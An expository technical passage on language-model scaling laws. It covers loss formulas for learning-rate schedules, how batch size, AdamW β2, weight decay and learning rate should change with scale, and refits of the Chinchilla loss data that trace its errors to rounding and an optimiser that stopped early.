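The Chinchilla formula describes only finished runs with one kind of schedule. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula for the loss at any step of any schedule. (Annealing is another word for decay.) With the letters changed to avoid a clash with compute and the size exponent, it is

L = L0 + A·S1^(−p) − k·S2.

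S1 is the sum of the learning rates so far and represents progress along the valley floor. S2 measures how much the rate has fallen. Tissue and colleagues noticed that the loss responds to a change in the rate with a delay, so they made each fall add to S2 gradually, over roughly the next thousand steps.

They fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, one constant and one cosine, with a model of 594 million parameters. The result was

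L = 2.628 + 0.429·S1^(−0.550) − 0.411·S2.

It then predicted the loss curves of several other schedules over 60,000 steps with a mean error of about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 nats.

At the peak rate used, 0.0002, S1 in the fitted formula is 4 for a constant run of 20,000 steps and 2 for a cosine decay to zero over the same number of steps. A full decay brings S2 to about 0.2, which lowers the loss by 0.08 nats.

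| Steps | Loss at a constant rate | Loss with cosine decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.83 | 2.84 |
| 60,000 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 100,000 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

The constant schedule gives slightly lower loss in the short training run because it has a larger S1, the sum of the learning rates over all steps, while cosine gives lower loss in the longer runs. Tissue and colleagues describe the constant schedule as having a shallower scaling slope, but the exponent p is 0.55 for both. Cosine always has half the S1 of a constant run, which multiplies the data term by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and it lowers the floor by 0.08. The slopes differ because of these coefficients, so a difference in slope on such a plot is not evidence of a different exponent.

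This version of the formula has no term for model size. When Tissue and colleagues trained models of several sizes, decay reduced the loss more for larger models, so they multiplied the S2 term by a power of N. This effect alone would favour larger models and raise the allocation exponent, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments matched decay lowered the exponent slightly. The dependence on size may also vary with the data. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) fitted a similar term to models trained on text and captioned images. The benefit of decay grew with model size when the loss was measured on text, but not on captions.

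Luo and colleagues kept the first part of the formula and changed the way a fall in the learning rate takes effect. They cut the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009 partway through a run and compared the loss with that of a constant run with the same summed learning rate. The gap rose to about 0.09 nats and levelled off, more slowly than the exponential form in Tissue and colleagues' formula allows. In their multi-power law, a cut in the rate from η_old to η_new therefore lowers the loss by

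b·(η_old − η_new)·[1 − (1 + c·x)^(−r)],

where x is the sum of the learning rates since the cut, divided by a power of the new rate. The full law adds up these reductions over every step. Luo and colleagues fitted both laws to the same three runs at each model size and tested them on schedules they had left out, some of them three times as long.

| Model size | Mean error, Tissue and colleagues | Mean error, Luo and colleagues | Worst error, Tissue and colleagues | Worst error, Luo and colleagues |
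|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.47% | 0.40% |
| 100 million | 0.22% | 0.13% | 0.94% | 0.58% |
| 400 million | 0.25% | 0.19% | 1.00% | 0.70% |

In another test, with a 400-million-parameter model and a target of 128,000 steps, the multi-power law had less than a third of the error of a Chinchilla-style fit and used about a fifth of the compute. It needs less compute because it uses every point on a loss curve instead of only the last. But neighbouring points on a curve are closely related, so a thousand of them hold much less information than a thousand separate runs. The law was less accurate at high peak learning rates and over long runs, and it does not account for differences in warmup. Luo and colleagues fitted each model size separately, so their law can be used to choose a schedule but not a model size.

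Functional scaling laws do include model size, but they come from theory. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, analysed a simple learning problem in which the model is a weighted sum of fixed features. Writing N for the number of features and t for the summed learning rate, they found

L − E ≈ N^(−q·s) + t^(−s) + accumulated noise.

Here s is larger for easier tasks, and q describes how quickly the features become less useful. Each step adds noise in proportion to the learning rate, and later steps gradually erase it. Li, Chen and colleagues show that their formula can be rewritten in nearly the same form as the multi-power law, and they use it to fit and predict the loss curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters.

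In this theory, decay can change the data exponent itself. At a constant rate η, the summed rate is proportional to ηD and the remaining noise to η, so the part of the loss that depends on training is roughly

(ηD)^(−s) + η.

If the learning rate is constant, a longer run needs a lower rate to reduce the noise, but a lower rate also slows learning. With the best compromise, this part of the loss falls as D^(−s/(1+s)). With decay, the rate can stay high for most of the run and fall only at the end, and for hard tasks the loss then falls as D^(−s).

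For a hard task with s = 0.3 and q = 1.5, the size exponent is 0.45, and decay raises the data exponent from 0.23 to 0.30. The allocation exponent therefore rises from 0.34 to 0.40, which is a larger change than Porian and colleagues measured and in the opposite direction. The two results do not strictly conflict, because Porian and colleagues used the same peak learning rate with and without decay, while the theory assumes the best peak rate for every budget. The theory also describes plain gradient descent on a much simpler model. Still, it shows that researchers who tune the peak rate cannot assume that decay affects only E.

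The same theory treats a larger batch as another way to reduce noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* that switching to a larger batch late in training quickly brought the loss down to that of a run with large batches throughout, in tests on language models with up to 1.1 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. A run with a constant learning rate can therefore get some of the benefit of decay if its batch size grows, and a scaling study that records only the learning rate would miss this effect.

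### Decay to zero or to a tenth of the peak

Hoffmann and colleagues ended their cosine schedule at 10% of the peak learning rate, and many developers have copied them. The formula of Tissue and colleagues predicts a lower loss when the rate decays to zero. With their fitted constants, stopping at a tenth of the peak loses about a tenth of the 0.08-nat reduction, or 0.008 nats. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that decaying the cosine to zero lowered the loss enough to match that of their best cooldown.

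Luo and colleagues used their law to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. The schedule they found held the rate constant for most of the run and then lowered it to less than a twentieth of the peak. In actual training, its loss was more than 0.02 nats lower than a standard cosine schedule's. Extending an ordinary cooldown to near zero did not match this loss, so the shape of the decay also mattered.

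A lower loss did not bring better benchmark results in Hägele and colleagues' one larger-scale comparison. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and averaged its scores on common tests. Cosine to 10% scored 46.26, cosine to zero 45.88, and a linear cooldown to zero 46.20. The differences are small, and the linear cooldown scored almost as well as cosine to 10% despite also ending at zero, so the final rate alone probably does not explain the lower score of cosine to zero.

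## Batch size and AdamW β2: settings that must change with scale

A run with a suitable schedule can still have too few steps if its batch size is too large. The best batch size depends on scale, so using one batch size for every model makes some of them perform worse than they could. Changing the batch size also changes the best learning rate, weight decay and AdamW β2.

### Few steps or noisy steps

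Porian and colleagues' smallest model has 5.2 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it trains on 103 million tokens, enough for only 197 steps at Kaplan's batch size of 524,288 tokens. Their largest model, with 902 million parameters, gets about 34,000 steps at the same batch size. A single step can move the parameters only so far before training becomes unstable, so the small model's parameters cannot move far in 197 steps, however accurate the gradients are. With batches of 20 sequences, or 41,000 tokens, the small model gets about 2,500 steps.

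Those steps are noisier because a gradient is an average over the text in its batch. Cutting the batch from 256 sequences to 20 raises the variance of the noise about 13-fold. Adam's running average of gradients, m, smooths out some of this noise. But Adam also divides m by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients, and v becomes noisier too.

With AdamW β2 at 0.95, v covers about 20 steps, whatever the batch size. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the two batch sizes give

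20 × 256 × 2,048 = 10.5 million tokens

20 × 20 × 2,048 = 0.8 million tokens.

In the small-batch run, AdamW therefore estimates the usual size of each gradient from less than a tenth as much text. To cover 10.5 million tokens again, v would have to average over 256 steps, which requires a β2 of about 0.996.

A short average does the most harm when a batch is unusual. Suppose a parameter's gradient normally has size 1, so that v is about 1, and then one batch gives a gradient of size 10. With AdamW β2 at 0.95, v jumps to 0.95 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, and Adam divides the large gradient by √v, or about 2.4. At 0.996, v rises only to 1.4 and Adam divides by 1.2. The short average thus roughly halves the effect of the batch that carried the most information about this parameter. These jumps are smaller in a large batch, because ordinary text dilutes rare words and odd passages.

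### The 642-run sweep

Porian and colleagues first kept AdamW β2 at 0.95 and got poor results with small batches, so they added 0.99 and 0.999 to the search. The final sweep had 642 runs on six model sizes, from 5 to 221 million parameters. For each model and batch size, they took the lowest loss among the three β2 values at every learning rate, then interpolated to find the best learning rate. They interpolated again across batch sizes to find the best batch size for each model. The best batch size grew with parameter count N as N^0.703, while the best learning rate fell as N^(−0.36).

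The table gives some of the settings they chose from these fits. The last column multiplies the batch size in tokens by 1/(1−β2).

| Model size (parameters) | Batch size (sequences) | Learning rate | AdamW β2 | Text covered by v (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 20 | 0.013 | 0.99 | 4 million |
| 57 million | 104 | 0.0059 | 0.99 | 21 million |
| 149 million | 192 | 0.0043 | 0.99 | 39 million |
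| 220 million | 256 | 0.0038 | 0.95 | 10 million |
| 901 million | 640 | 0.0024 | 0.95 | 26 million |

Batch size and learning rate change smoothly with model size, but AdamW β2 takes only two values. As a result, the amount of text over which AdamW averages squared gradients to estimate v grows almost tenfold across the smaller models, then drops by nearly three-quarters between 149 and 220 million parameters.

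When Porian and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the runs that used an AdamW β2 of 0.95, the best batch size stopped shrinking for small models, and the points no longer followed one clean power law. They found that 0.95 worked poorly for batches of 128 sequences (about 262,000 tokens) or fewer.

The experiment that lowered the allocation exponent to 0.497 changed batch size, learning rate and AdamW β2 together, so it did not measure the effect of β2 alone. β2 probably did little to cause the high exponent, because the reproduction of the Kaplan recipe used 0.95 with 256 sequences per batch, and the later sweep led to the same value for that batch size. β2 still mattered because the smaller batches needed a higher value to work well.

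If Porian and colleagues had shrunk the batches but left AdamW β2 at 0.95, loss would have risen mostly for the smallest models, which had the smallest batches. This would have raised the small-model end of the IsoFLOP curves and moved their minima towards larger models, mainly at small compute budgets. The fitted exponent for optimal model size would then have been too low, whereas a fixed large batch makes it too high.

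### Changing AdamW β2 alone

The sweep used 2.04 × 10^20 FLOPs. Porian and colleagues estimate that they could have found similar settings for 7% of that, by tuning models of up to 57 million parameters and choosing AdamW β2 from the batch size with a simple rule. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, proposed such a rule. They measure how many tokens a run must process before a gradient's weight in v falls by half, and keep that number fixed when the batch size changes:

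new AdamW β2 = (old AdamW β2)^(new batch / old batch).

When the batch size drops from 256 sequences to 20, a β2 of 0.95 becomes 0.95^(20/256), or 0.996. With a drop from 512 sequences to one, it becomes 0.9999.

The rule comes from experiments on a model with 30 million parameters, trained on 600 million tokens with batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. The experiments tuned the learning rate, β1 and AdamW's β2 together for each batch size. Keeping β2's half-life fixed in tokens worked well at every batch size, while keeping β2 itself fixed did badly at small ones. The usual β1 of 0.9 was good throughout. The best learning rate rose only about threefold between batches of 1 and 1,024 sequences, whereas the common rule of scaling it with the square root of the batch size would give a 32-fold rise.

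A second experiment isolates the effect of AdamW β2 more cleanly. In 2024 Lechao Xiao trained a small model at several batch sizes, tuning the learning rate but keeping AdamW β2 at 0.95, and found that batches of 16 and 32 sequences did worse than batches of 128 and 256. Marek and colleagues repeated the experiment with AdamW β2 rescaled by their rule and no further tuning, and the small batches did as well as the large ones. They also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on one sequence at a time. Rescaling AdamW β2 gave a lower loss than leaving it unchanged. It also beat a standard run with 512 sequences per batch, though that run used default settings, which made it easier to beat. When they tuned the learning rate for both batch sizes on a 124-million-parameter model, the two performed equally well.

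Changing AdamW β2 alone can therefore create or remove a penalty on small batches. These tests each compare batch sizes at a single model size, so they do not show how much β2 moves the allocation exponent. Measuring that effect would require training a grid of models at several compute budgets twice, once with β2 fixed and once with it rescaled.

The results also cast doubt on attempts to measure the best batch size. If small batches do badly partly because AdamW's β2 is set to a value that suits large ones, the batch size that looks best in a study with a fixed β2 depends on the value chosen.

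### Three laws for the best batch size

Several groups have fitted power laws for the batch size that gives the lowest loss, and their exponents differ about as much as those for model size. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, puts three of them in the same units. One comes from DeepSeek's 2024 report on its first language model. Another, the Step Law, comes from Houyi Li and colleagues (2025), who trained about 3,000 models. The lowest exponent is from Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, a study of about 400 models. With batch size M and data D both in tokens, the laws are

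DeepSeek: M = 0.086 · D^0.688

Step Law: M = 0.58 · D^0.571

Bergsma and colleagues: M = 63 · D^0.383.

| Training data (tokens) | DeepSeek | Step Law | Bergsma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.65 million | 0.30 million | 0.42 million |
| 100 billion | 3.2 million | 1.1 million | 1.0 million |
| 1 trillion | 16 million | 4.1 million | 2.5 million |
| 10 trillion | 76 million | 15 million | 6 million |

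The Step Law and the law of Bergsma and colleagues give nearly the same batch size at 100 billion tokens. At 10 trillion tokens, their batch sizes differ by a factor of 2.6, and the batch size from DeepSeek's law is 13 times the smallest of the three.

Part of the disagreement comes from which runs each group compared. DeepSeek fitted the best batch size as C^0.327 and the best amount of data as C^0.475, and Schaipp divides the first exponent by the second to get a best batch size proportional to D^0.688. That exponent describes models in which N and D grow together, as does the 0.703 from Porian et al., who used 20 tokens per parameter throughout. Houyi Li et al. and Bergsma et al. varied N and D separately and found that the best batch size depended on D alone.

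Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, also varied model size N and data D separately, but found a small effect of model size, with the best batch size growing as N^0.145 · D^0.460. A study that only trained models with N proportional to D would find the sum of the two exponents, 0.605, instead of the 0.460 for data alone. This explains some of the gap between DeepSeek's exponent and the lower ones, but not why the Step Law and Bergsma and colleagues disagree.

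The best batch size is also hard to measure, because the loss hardly changes near it. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens with batches from 63 to 8,064 sequences. The best batch size, 252 sequences, gave a loss of 2.563 nats. A batch size of 63 gave 2.579 and 1,008 gave 2.592, so a 16-fold range stayed within 0.03 nats of the best. With differences this small, chance can determine which batch size has the lowest loss. When Ajroldi and colleagues trained the same small model from four random starting points, the best batch size was 32 sequences for some and 64 for others. Fitting a smooth curved surface to all the losses, instead of taking the lowest one, cut the standard deviation of the estimate from 18 sequences to 7.

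For the same reason, a moderate error in batch size wastes little compute. Schaipp estimates that the batch sizes that waste no more than 5% of compute span about a factor of four. The laws in the table disagree by less than this factor at 100 billion tokens, but by much more at 10 trillion.

### A loss formula with separate terms for batch size and steps

To measure the best batch size directly, researchers have to try many batch sizes for every combination of model and data, and then they use only the winner from each set. Houyi Li and colleagues spent nearly a million GPU-hours on their runs. Schaipp instead fits one formula to all the runs, including those with poor batch sizes. The data term of the Chinchilla surface becomes two terms, one for the batch size M and one for the number of steps K. With some letters changed to avoid a clash with compute and the data exponent, this three-term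 law is

L = E + A/N^α + P/M^p + Q/K^q.

A larger batch lowers the third term by making the gradients less noisy, and more steps lower the fourth by giving the optimiser more updates to reduce the loss. Theoretical results on optimisation have the same form, with p and q both equal to one half.

Since D = M·K, a larger batch leaves fewer steps for the same data. Replacing K by D/M makes the last two terms

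P·M^(−p) + Q·M^q·D^(−q).

The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to M is zero:

p·P·M^(−p−1) = q·Q·M^(q−1)·D^(−q).

Collecting the powers of M gives

M* = (pP/qQ)^(1/(p+q)) · D^(q/(p+q)).

The best batch size is therefore a power of D and doesn't depend on N. If p and q were both one half, it would grow as the square root of D. Schaipp's fit to the Step Law runs gives p = 0.139 and q = 0.182, hence

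M* = 0.667 · D^0.566,

almost exactly the Step Law. For this fit Schaipp left out the largest token budgets at each model size. A direct fit to the winning batch sizes was much less stable. With all the data it gave 0.47 · D^0.584, but without the largest budgets it gave 6.29 · D^0.468. For a trillion tokens, the recommended batch falls from 4.8 to 2.6 million tokens.

Removing those runs lowers the exponent by 0.116, more than half of the gap between the Step Law's exponent and that of Bergsma and colleagues, so the two groups could disagree largely because their runs cover different ranges. The three-term law also works better on sparse data. When Schaipp kept only two randomly chosen batch sizes for each model and token budget, the three-term law still gave an exponent of 0.555, while the direct fit gave 0.210.

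The law is far less reliable for dividing compute between model size and data. With the best batch at every D, its last two terms combine into a single data term with exponent pq/(p+q), or 0.079. The size exponent is 0.132, so the allocation exponent would be 0.079/0.211, or 0.37. Schaipp also fitted the ordinary Chinchilla surface to the runs with the best batch sizes and got a size exponent of 0.166 and a data exponent of 0.336, which would make the allocation exponent 0.67.

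Both values come from the same training runs, so differences in training can't explain the gap of 0.30. The irreducible loss E is 1.26 nats in the Chinchilla fit but practically zero in the three-term fit. With an exponent of only 0.079, the data term shrinks so slowly that it can act like a constant, and it still contributes 1.2 nats at 100 billion tokens. When Schaipp pushed the fit towards a higher E, E rose to 0.73 and the batch-size law changed little. The size term is also hard to estimate precisely because the models cover a narrow range, from 59 million to 1.07 billion parameters. Schaipp advises against relying on the three-term law for allocation.

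On a second set of runs, from the OpenEuroLLM project, the fitted p and q imply that the best batch size grows as about D^0.69. Schaipp suspects that the two sets give different results because their training set-ups differ, for example in AdamW β2, for which the project used different values in its larger models.

### Optimal and critical batch size

The optimal batch size gives the lowest loss for a fixed model and amount of data. The critical batch size is the size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens (D_min) to reach a given loss, and it is a compromise between time and compute. In practice, loss usually gets worse when batches become very small. But under the formula behind Kaplan's batch-size correction, any increase in batch size raises the number of tokens needed, so the optimal batch would be a single sequence.

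Bergsma and colleagues measured both the optimal and critical batch sizes. To find the critical size, they trained models at each batch size on several amounts of data and fitted a curve of loss against D. They used each curve to find how many tokens that batch size needed to reach a chosen loss, then fitted the formula from Kaplan's correction to those numbers. The critical batch size grew as the power 0.462 of D_min. At 100 billion tokens, it is about 12 million tokens, compared with an optimal batch of 1 million. A developer can choose a batch size between the two to finish training sooner, but this uses some extra compute.

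Hanlin Zhang and colleagues had earlier found an exponent of 0.47 for the critical batch size, using a constant learning rate and no weight decay. The agreement with Bergsma and colleagues' 0.462 is encouraging but partly luck, because that figure comes from their smaller runs alone. When Bergsma and colleagues included all their runs, the exponent rose to between 0.49 and 0.53.

Both groups found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had treated it as depending only on the loss. At the same loss, a larger model has trained on fewer tokens. If the critical batch size depends on data, it is therefore smaller for the larger model, which wastes more compute when all models train with the same large batch. Kaplan's correction ignored this difference, so a correction based on data would probably have lowered the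 exponent to somewhat below 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they retrained with properly tuned batch sizes and kept Kaplan's other choices, which suggests that the difference is small.

Bergsma and colleagues aren't sure why very small batches do worse. They kept AdamW β2 at 0.95 throughout and suggest that the Adam averages may need tuning too. The results of Marek and colleagues make the untuned β2 a likely cause. It could also help explain the low exponent of 0.383. The best batches are smallest when there is little data, so a low β2 would raise the apparent optimum most there and flatten the line. Porian and colleagues did tune β2 in their sweep and got a much steeper line. However, the two sweeps differ in other ways, and neither group tested this explanation.

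### Weight decay

Weight decay also has to change with batch size. At every step, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, and then adds the new update. The effect of an old update therefore fades, and the weights reflect roughly the last 1/(ηλ) updates. Since a run with batch size B has D/B steps, the fraction of the run that this covers is

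τ = B/(ηλD).

For the 610-million-parameter model, Bergsma and colleagues found that the best AdamW timescale τ stayed the same for batches from 63 to 2,016 sequences. If the learning rate η and the number of training tokens D are fixed, the weight decay λ must therefore double when the batch doubles, and the common default of λ = 0.1 is right at only one batch size. Tuning the weight decay also halved the loss penalty on the smallest batch in that experiment, from 0.032 to 0.016 nats.

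Across models with 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter, the best value followed

τ = 1.084 · (D/N)^(−0.527).

This gives 0.22 at 20 tokens per parameter, so the final weights should reflect about the last fifth of training. At 1,280 tokens per parameter it gives 0.025.

Porian and colleagues designed their study to remove errors that change with scale, but by this standard, their tuned runs still seem to contain one. They fixed ηλ at 0.0001, so the weights always reflected about the last 10,000 updates. At 20 tokens per parameter, their smallest model trains for 2,500 steps and has a τ of about 4, while their largest trains for 13,800 steps and has a τ of about 0.7. If 0.22 is the right τ, the weight decay was about 18 times too weak for the smallest model and 3 times too weak for the largest. This comparison is rough because Bergsma and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero during each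 run, whereas the tuned runs kept it constant. The effect on loss is also probably small.

A fixed weight decay may affect the allocation exponent less than it affects the loss. Along one IsoFLOP curve, with batch size and learning rate also fixed, halving the model size doubles the data, which halves τ. It also quadruples the number of tokens per parameter, which roughly halves the recommended τ. If the weight decay is wrong, it is therefore wrong by about the same factor for every model on the curve, and the lowest point should hardly move.

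### Learning-rate laws

The best learning rate depends on the batch size, so the two need to be fitted together. Ajroldi and colleagues trained models with 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. They used a grid of batch sizes and learning rates, and ended each run with a cooldown. They left the 1.7-billion-parameter model out of the fits as a test. The predicted batch sizes for it were off by 22% on average and the predicted learning rates by 37%.

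| Fit | Best learning rate | Power of N when D grows with N | Value for 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues | 3.7 · N^(−0.36) | −0.36 | 0.0021 |
| Step Law | 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307 | −0.41 | 0.0010 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.371 · N^(−0.417) · D^0.086 | −0.33 | 0.0005 |

Although the formulas look very different, they largely agree on how the learning rate should change when a model and its training data grow together. The learning rates they give differ by a factor of four, but a constant error is less likely to change the slope of a scaling fit than an error that varies with scale.

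Ajroldi and colleagues fit how the best learning rate changes with the amount of data, and find that it rises slightly with more data if the batch size is free to change but falls if the batch size is fixed. They suggest that these results are compatible because more data favours larger batches, which allow a higher learning rate. A rule for changing the learning rate with data therefore also needs to specify whether and how the batch size changes.

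The best learning rate and batch size also depend on whether the run ends with a decay. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the learning rate that worked best after a cooldown was up to four times higher than the one that worked best just before it, and the best batch was often smaller. A higher learning rate and a smaller batch both add noise, which the cooldown then removes. Settings chosen from runs at a constant learning rate may therefore be wrong for runs that end with a decay. This does not explain the gap between the first and last rows of the table. Porian and colleagues tuned without decay, which should have given them the lower value, but theirs is higher.

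Warmup could also have affected the batch-size law of Ajroldi and colleagues. They used 2,000 warmup steps at every batch size, so larger batches used more tokens for warmup. In a run of 6 billion tokens, warmup takes up 17% of the data with 128 sequences per batch but only 2% with 16. They left out runs where warmup would exceed 30% of the data. The remaining difference still puts large batches at a disadvantage in short runs, which could make the best batch size appear to grow faster with data than it does.

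### A predicted batch size that was too large

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* tested its fitted settings against a run with a smaller batch. Its model differs from the others here because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token and trains with Muon instead of AdamW. The smaller batch raised the average benchmark score by 0.46 percentage points, with significant improvements on ten benchmarks, a significant decline on one and no clear change on 48. About three of these 59 differences would be expected to look significant by chance, but ten improvements against one decline is still good evidence that the smaller batch was better. The paper concludes that the predicted batch was too large, the predicted learning rate was wrong, or both.

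The developers then checked whether the text used to measure the loss was the problem. Ranking their models by loss on held-out training documents matched the ranking by benchmark score only 42% of the time. Agreement rose to 93% when they measured loss on selected benchmark data, and to 87% on selected web pages. No dataset was clearly the best, so they averaged the settings predicted from several.

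### The allocation exponent after tuning

Ajroldi and colleagues also fitted the loss surface, using only the run with the best batch size and learning rate for each combination of N and D. With the Chinchilla formula, they got α = 0.281 and β = 0.253, which give an allocation exponent of 0.47. This supports the finding of Porian and colleagues that tuned runs give an exponent near one half, although Ajroldi and colleagues trained on different text and used a cooldown instead of a constant learning rate.

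The Chinchilla formula fitted the extremes poorly, however. Its errors showed that extra data helped large models more than the formula allows. A newer formula called Skaling raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k at about 0.41, the typical error on the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.017 to 0.006 nats. The extra power does not change where the sum is lowest, so the allocation exponent is still β/(α+β). But the fitted values of α and β are now 0.491 and 0.350, which gives an exponent of 0.42 instead of 0.47.

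## Refitting the published data: Chinchilla and Llama 3

Ajroldi and colleagues got a lower allocation exponent a when they fitted a different formula to the same training runs. Other researchers have refitted the published runs behind Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3. For Chinchilla, fits that all use the same loss formula give values of a from 0.46 to 0.57.

### Recovering the Chinchilla runs from a figure

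Hoffmann and colleagues did not release a table of their losses, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered them from a chart in the original paper. Each dot is a training run. Its position gives the model size and compute, and its colour gives the final loss. The chart is a vector graphic, so the file stores the coordinates and colour code of every dot, and a program can read them directly.

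The recovered numbers are slightly imprecise. The colour scale has only 256 shades for losses from 2 to 5 nats, which limits the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01 nats. The model-size axis has no tick marks, so the researchers assumed that each label was centred on its value. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs and excluded five from their main fit. Those five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute.

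Besiroglu and colleagues then repeated Approach 3 on the remaining 240 runs, using the same loss surface and Huber loss, and a similar grid of starting points.

| Constant | Published in 2022 | Refit of 240 runs | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
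| a = β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

B changed fivefold, but its standard error is large enough that the change could be due to chance. Only E and β differ by clearly more than chance would allow. These two changes largely offset each other over the range of the data, because a higher irreducible loss E leaves less of the loss to the data term B/D^β, which then has to shrink faster. The next table gives E + B/D^β for both sets of constants.

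| Training tokens | Published constants (nats) | Refit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.275 | 2.276 |
| 100 billion | 1.995 | 2.015 |
| 1 trillion | 1.850 | 1.902 |
| 10 trillion | 1.775 | 1.854 |

The two columns are almost equal at 10 billion tokens but differ by 0.08 nats at 10 trillion. The runs stopped at 500 billion tokens, so there is no data to show which set of constants is more accurate where they differ most.

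The refit also resolves a contradiction within the Chinchilla paper. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Approaches 1 and 2, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the optimum on the published loss surface is about 70. The ratio depends on how the constants are rounded. At Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOPs, the constants in the table above give 59 tokens per parameter, and the rounded ones printed in the paper give 93. The refitted constants give a 73-billion-parameter model trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20.

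### Rounding and an optimiser that stopped early

The paper prints β as 0.28, while a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. The difference looks trivial, but β is an exponent applied to a very large number. At 100 billion tokens, the data term is larger by a factor of

(10^11)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13,

which raises the predicted loss by 0.04 nats, several times the error from reading the colours. On a statistical measure of fit called the log-likelihood, restoring the missing digits closed 87% of the gap between the printed constants and the refit. The remaining gap was still far too large to be chance.

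Sebastian Borgeaud, a Chinchilla lead author, explained the rest after Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version. The original code minimised the average of the Huber losses over all runs when it should have minimised their sum. The best constants are the same in both cases, but the search routine, L-BFGS-B, stops when further improvement is very small, and averaging divided every improvement by the number of runs. With the Huber threshold of 0.001, a 1% error in one run's predicted loss adds about 0.00001 to the sum, but only about 0.00000002 to an average over 400 runs. The routine therefore stopped before it reached the best fit.

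The same fault explains the implausibly narrow range that Hoffmann and colleagues gave for the exponent *a* under Approach 3, from 0.454 to 0.455. They got the range by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on random samples of the runs. Each refit also stopped early and stayed close to its starting values, so the estimates hardly varied. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which corresponds to an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so making this one 50 times narrower, to match the original range, would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000.

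Two years later, Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked the interval with an automatic tool. They extracted 115 runs from the chart of the IsoFLOP curves, which plots loss on an axis, so they did not have to match colours to losses. Their bootstrap gave an interval about 0.045 wide, centred near 0.50, so careless digitising does not explain the wide interval. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the constants of the finished fit, which again keeps the refits from moving far.

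Even with the corrected interval, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with their fit for budgets of 10^26 FLOPs or more. By 2024, other studies had already used the faulty constants. In a summary of their work, Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of how long to train a model that will serve many users, the carbon footprint of training, and whether developers will run out of text. Several of the listed studies are from their own organisation.

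### Five runs out of 245

The refitted exponent depends on which runs the fit includes. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five unusual runs back, β rose from 0.366 to 0.452 and its standard error nearly tripled. They list a as 0.512 for this fit, but their exponents give 0.452/(0.345 + 0.452), or 0.567. Czech and colleagues got similar constants from 217 digitised Chinchilla runs with budgets below 10^21 FLOPs.

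| Runs fitted | Errors measured on | E | α | β | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 400, search stopped early | Logarithm of loss | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.46 |
| 240 digitised | Logarithm of loss | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 |
| 245 digitised | Logarithm of loss | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.57 |
| 217 digitised | Logarithm of loss | 1.89 | 0.352 | 0.443 | 0.56 |
| 217 digitised | Loss itself | 1.91 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.57 |

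The size exponent α hardly changes between these fits, while β and E rise together. Measuring errors on the loss instead of its logarithm changes a by only 0.01, but the choice of runs changes it by 0.05 or more. The five excluded runs have more than two parameters per token, which is far from anything a developer would train, and the formula may not hold there. That is a good reason to leave them out, but doing so is still a judgement, and it changes a about as much as correcting the optimiser did.

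### Errors in the parameter counts

The refits take the published parameter counts as given. However, Schaeffer and colleagues got lower counts for all 50 models when they applied the standard formula to the published model dimensions. They matched 44 of the 50 published counts by assuming that each attention layer has five blocks of weights instead of the usual four. Nobody has confirmed that Hoffmann and colleagues counted this way.

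The choice of count also has little effect on how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with scale. The ratio falls by 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute with the printed counts and by 0.6 with the standard formula, and both trends are small compared with their uncertainty.

To find out what kind of counting error would matter, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately distorted the counts and refitted the surface each time. Random errors mostly made the constants less certain. A distortion that stretched the range of sizes did much more. They replaced each model size N with

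μ·(N/μ)^s,

where μ is the typical size in the set. If s is above one, large models look larger than they are and small models look smaller. The losses stay the same, so the fitted formula has to spread the same improvement over a wider range of sizes, and the size exponent becomes α/s. The data exponent does not change, and the allocation exponent becomes

a = β/(α/s + β).

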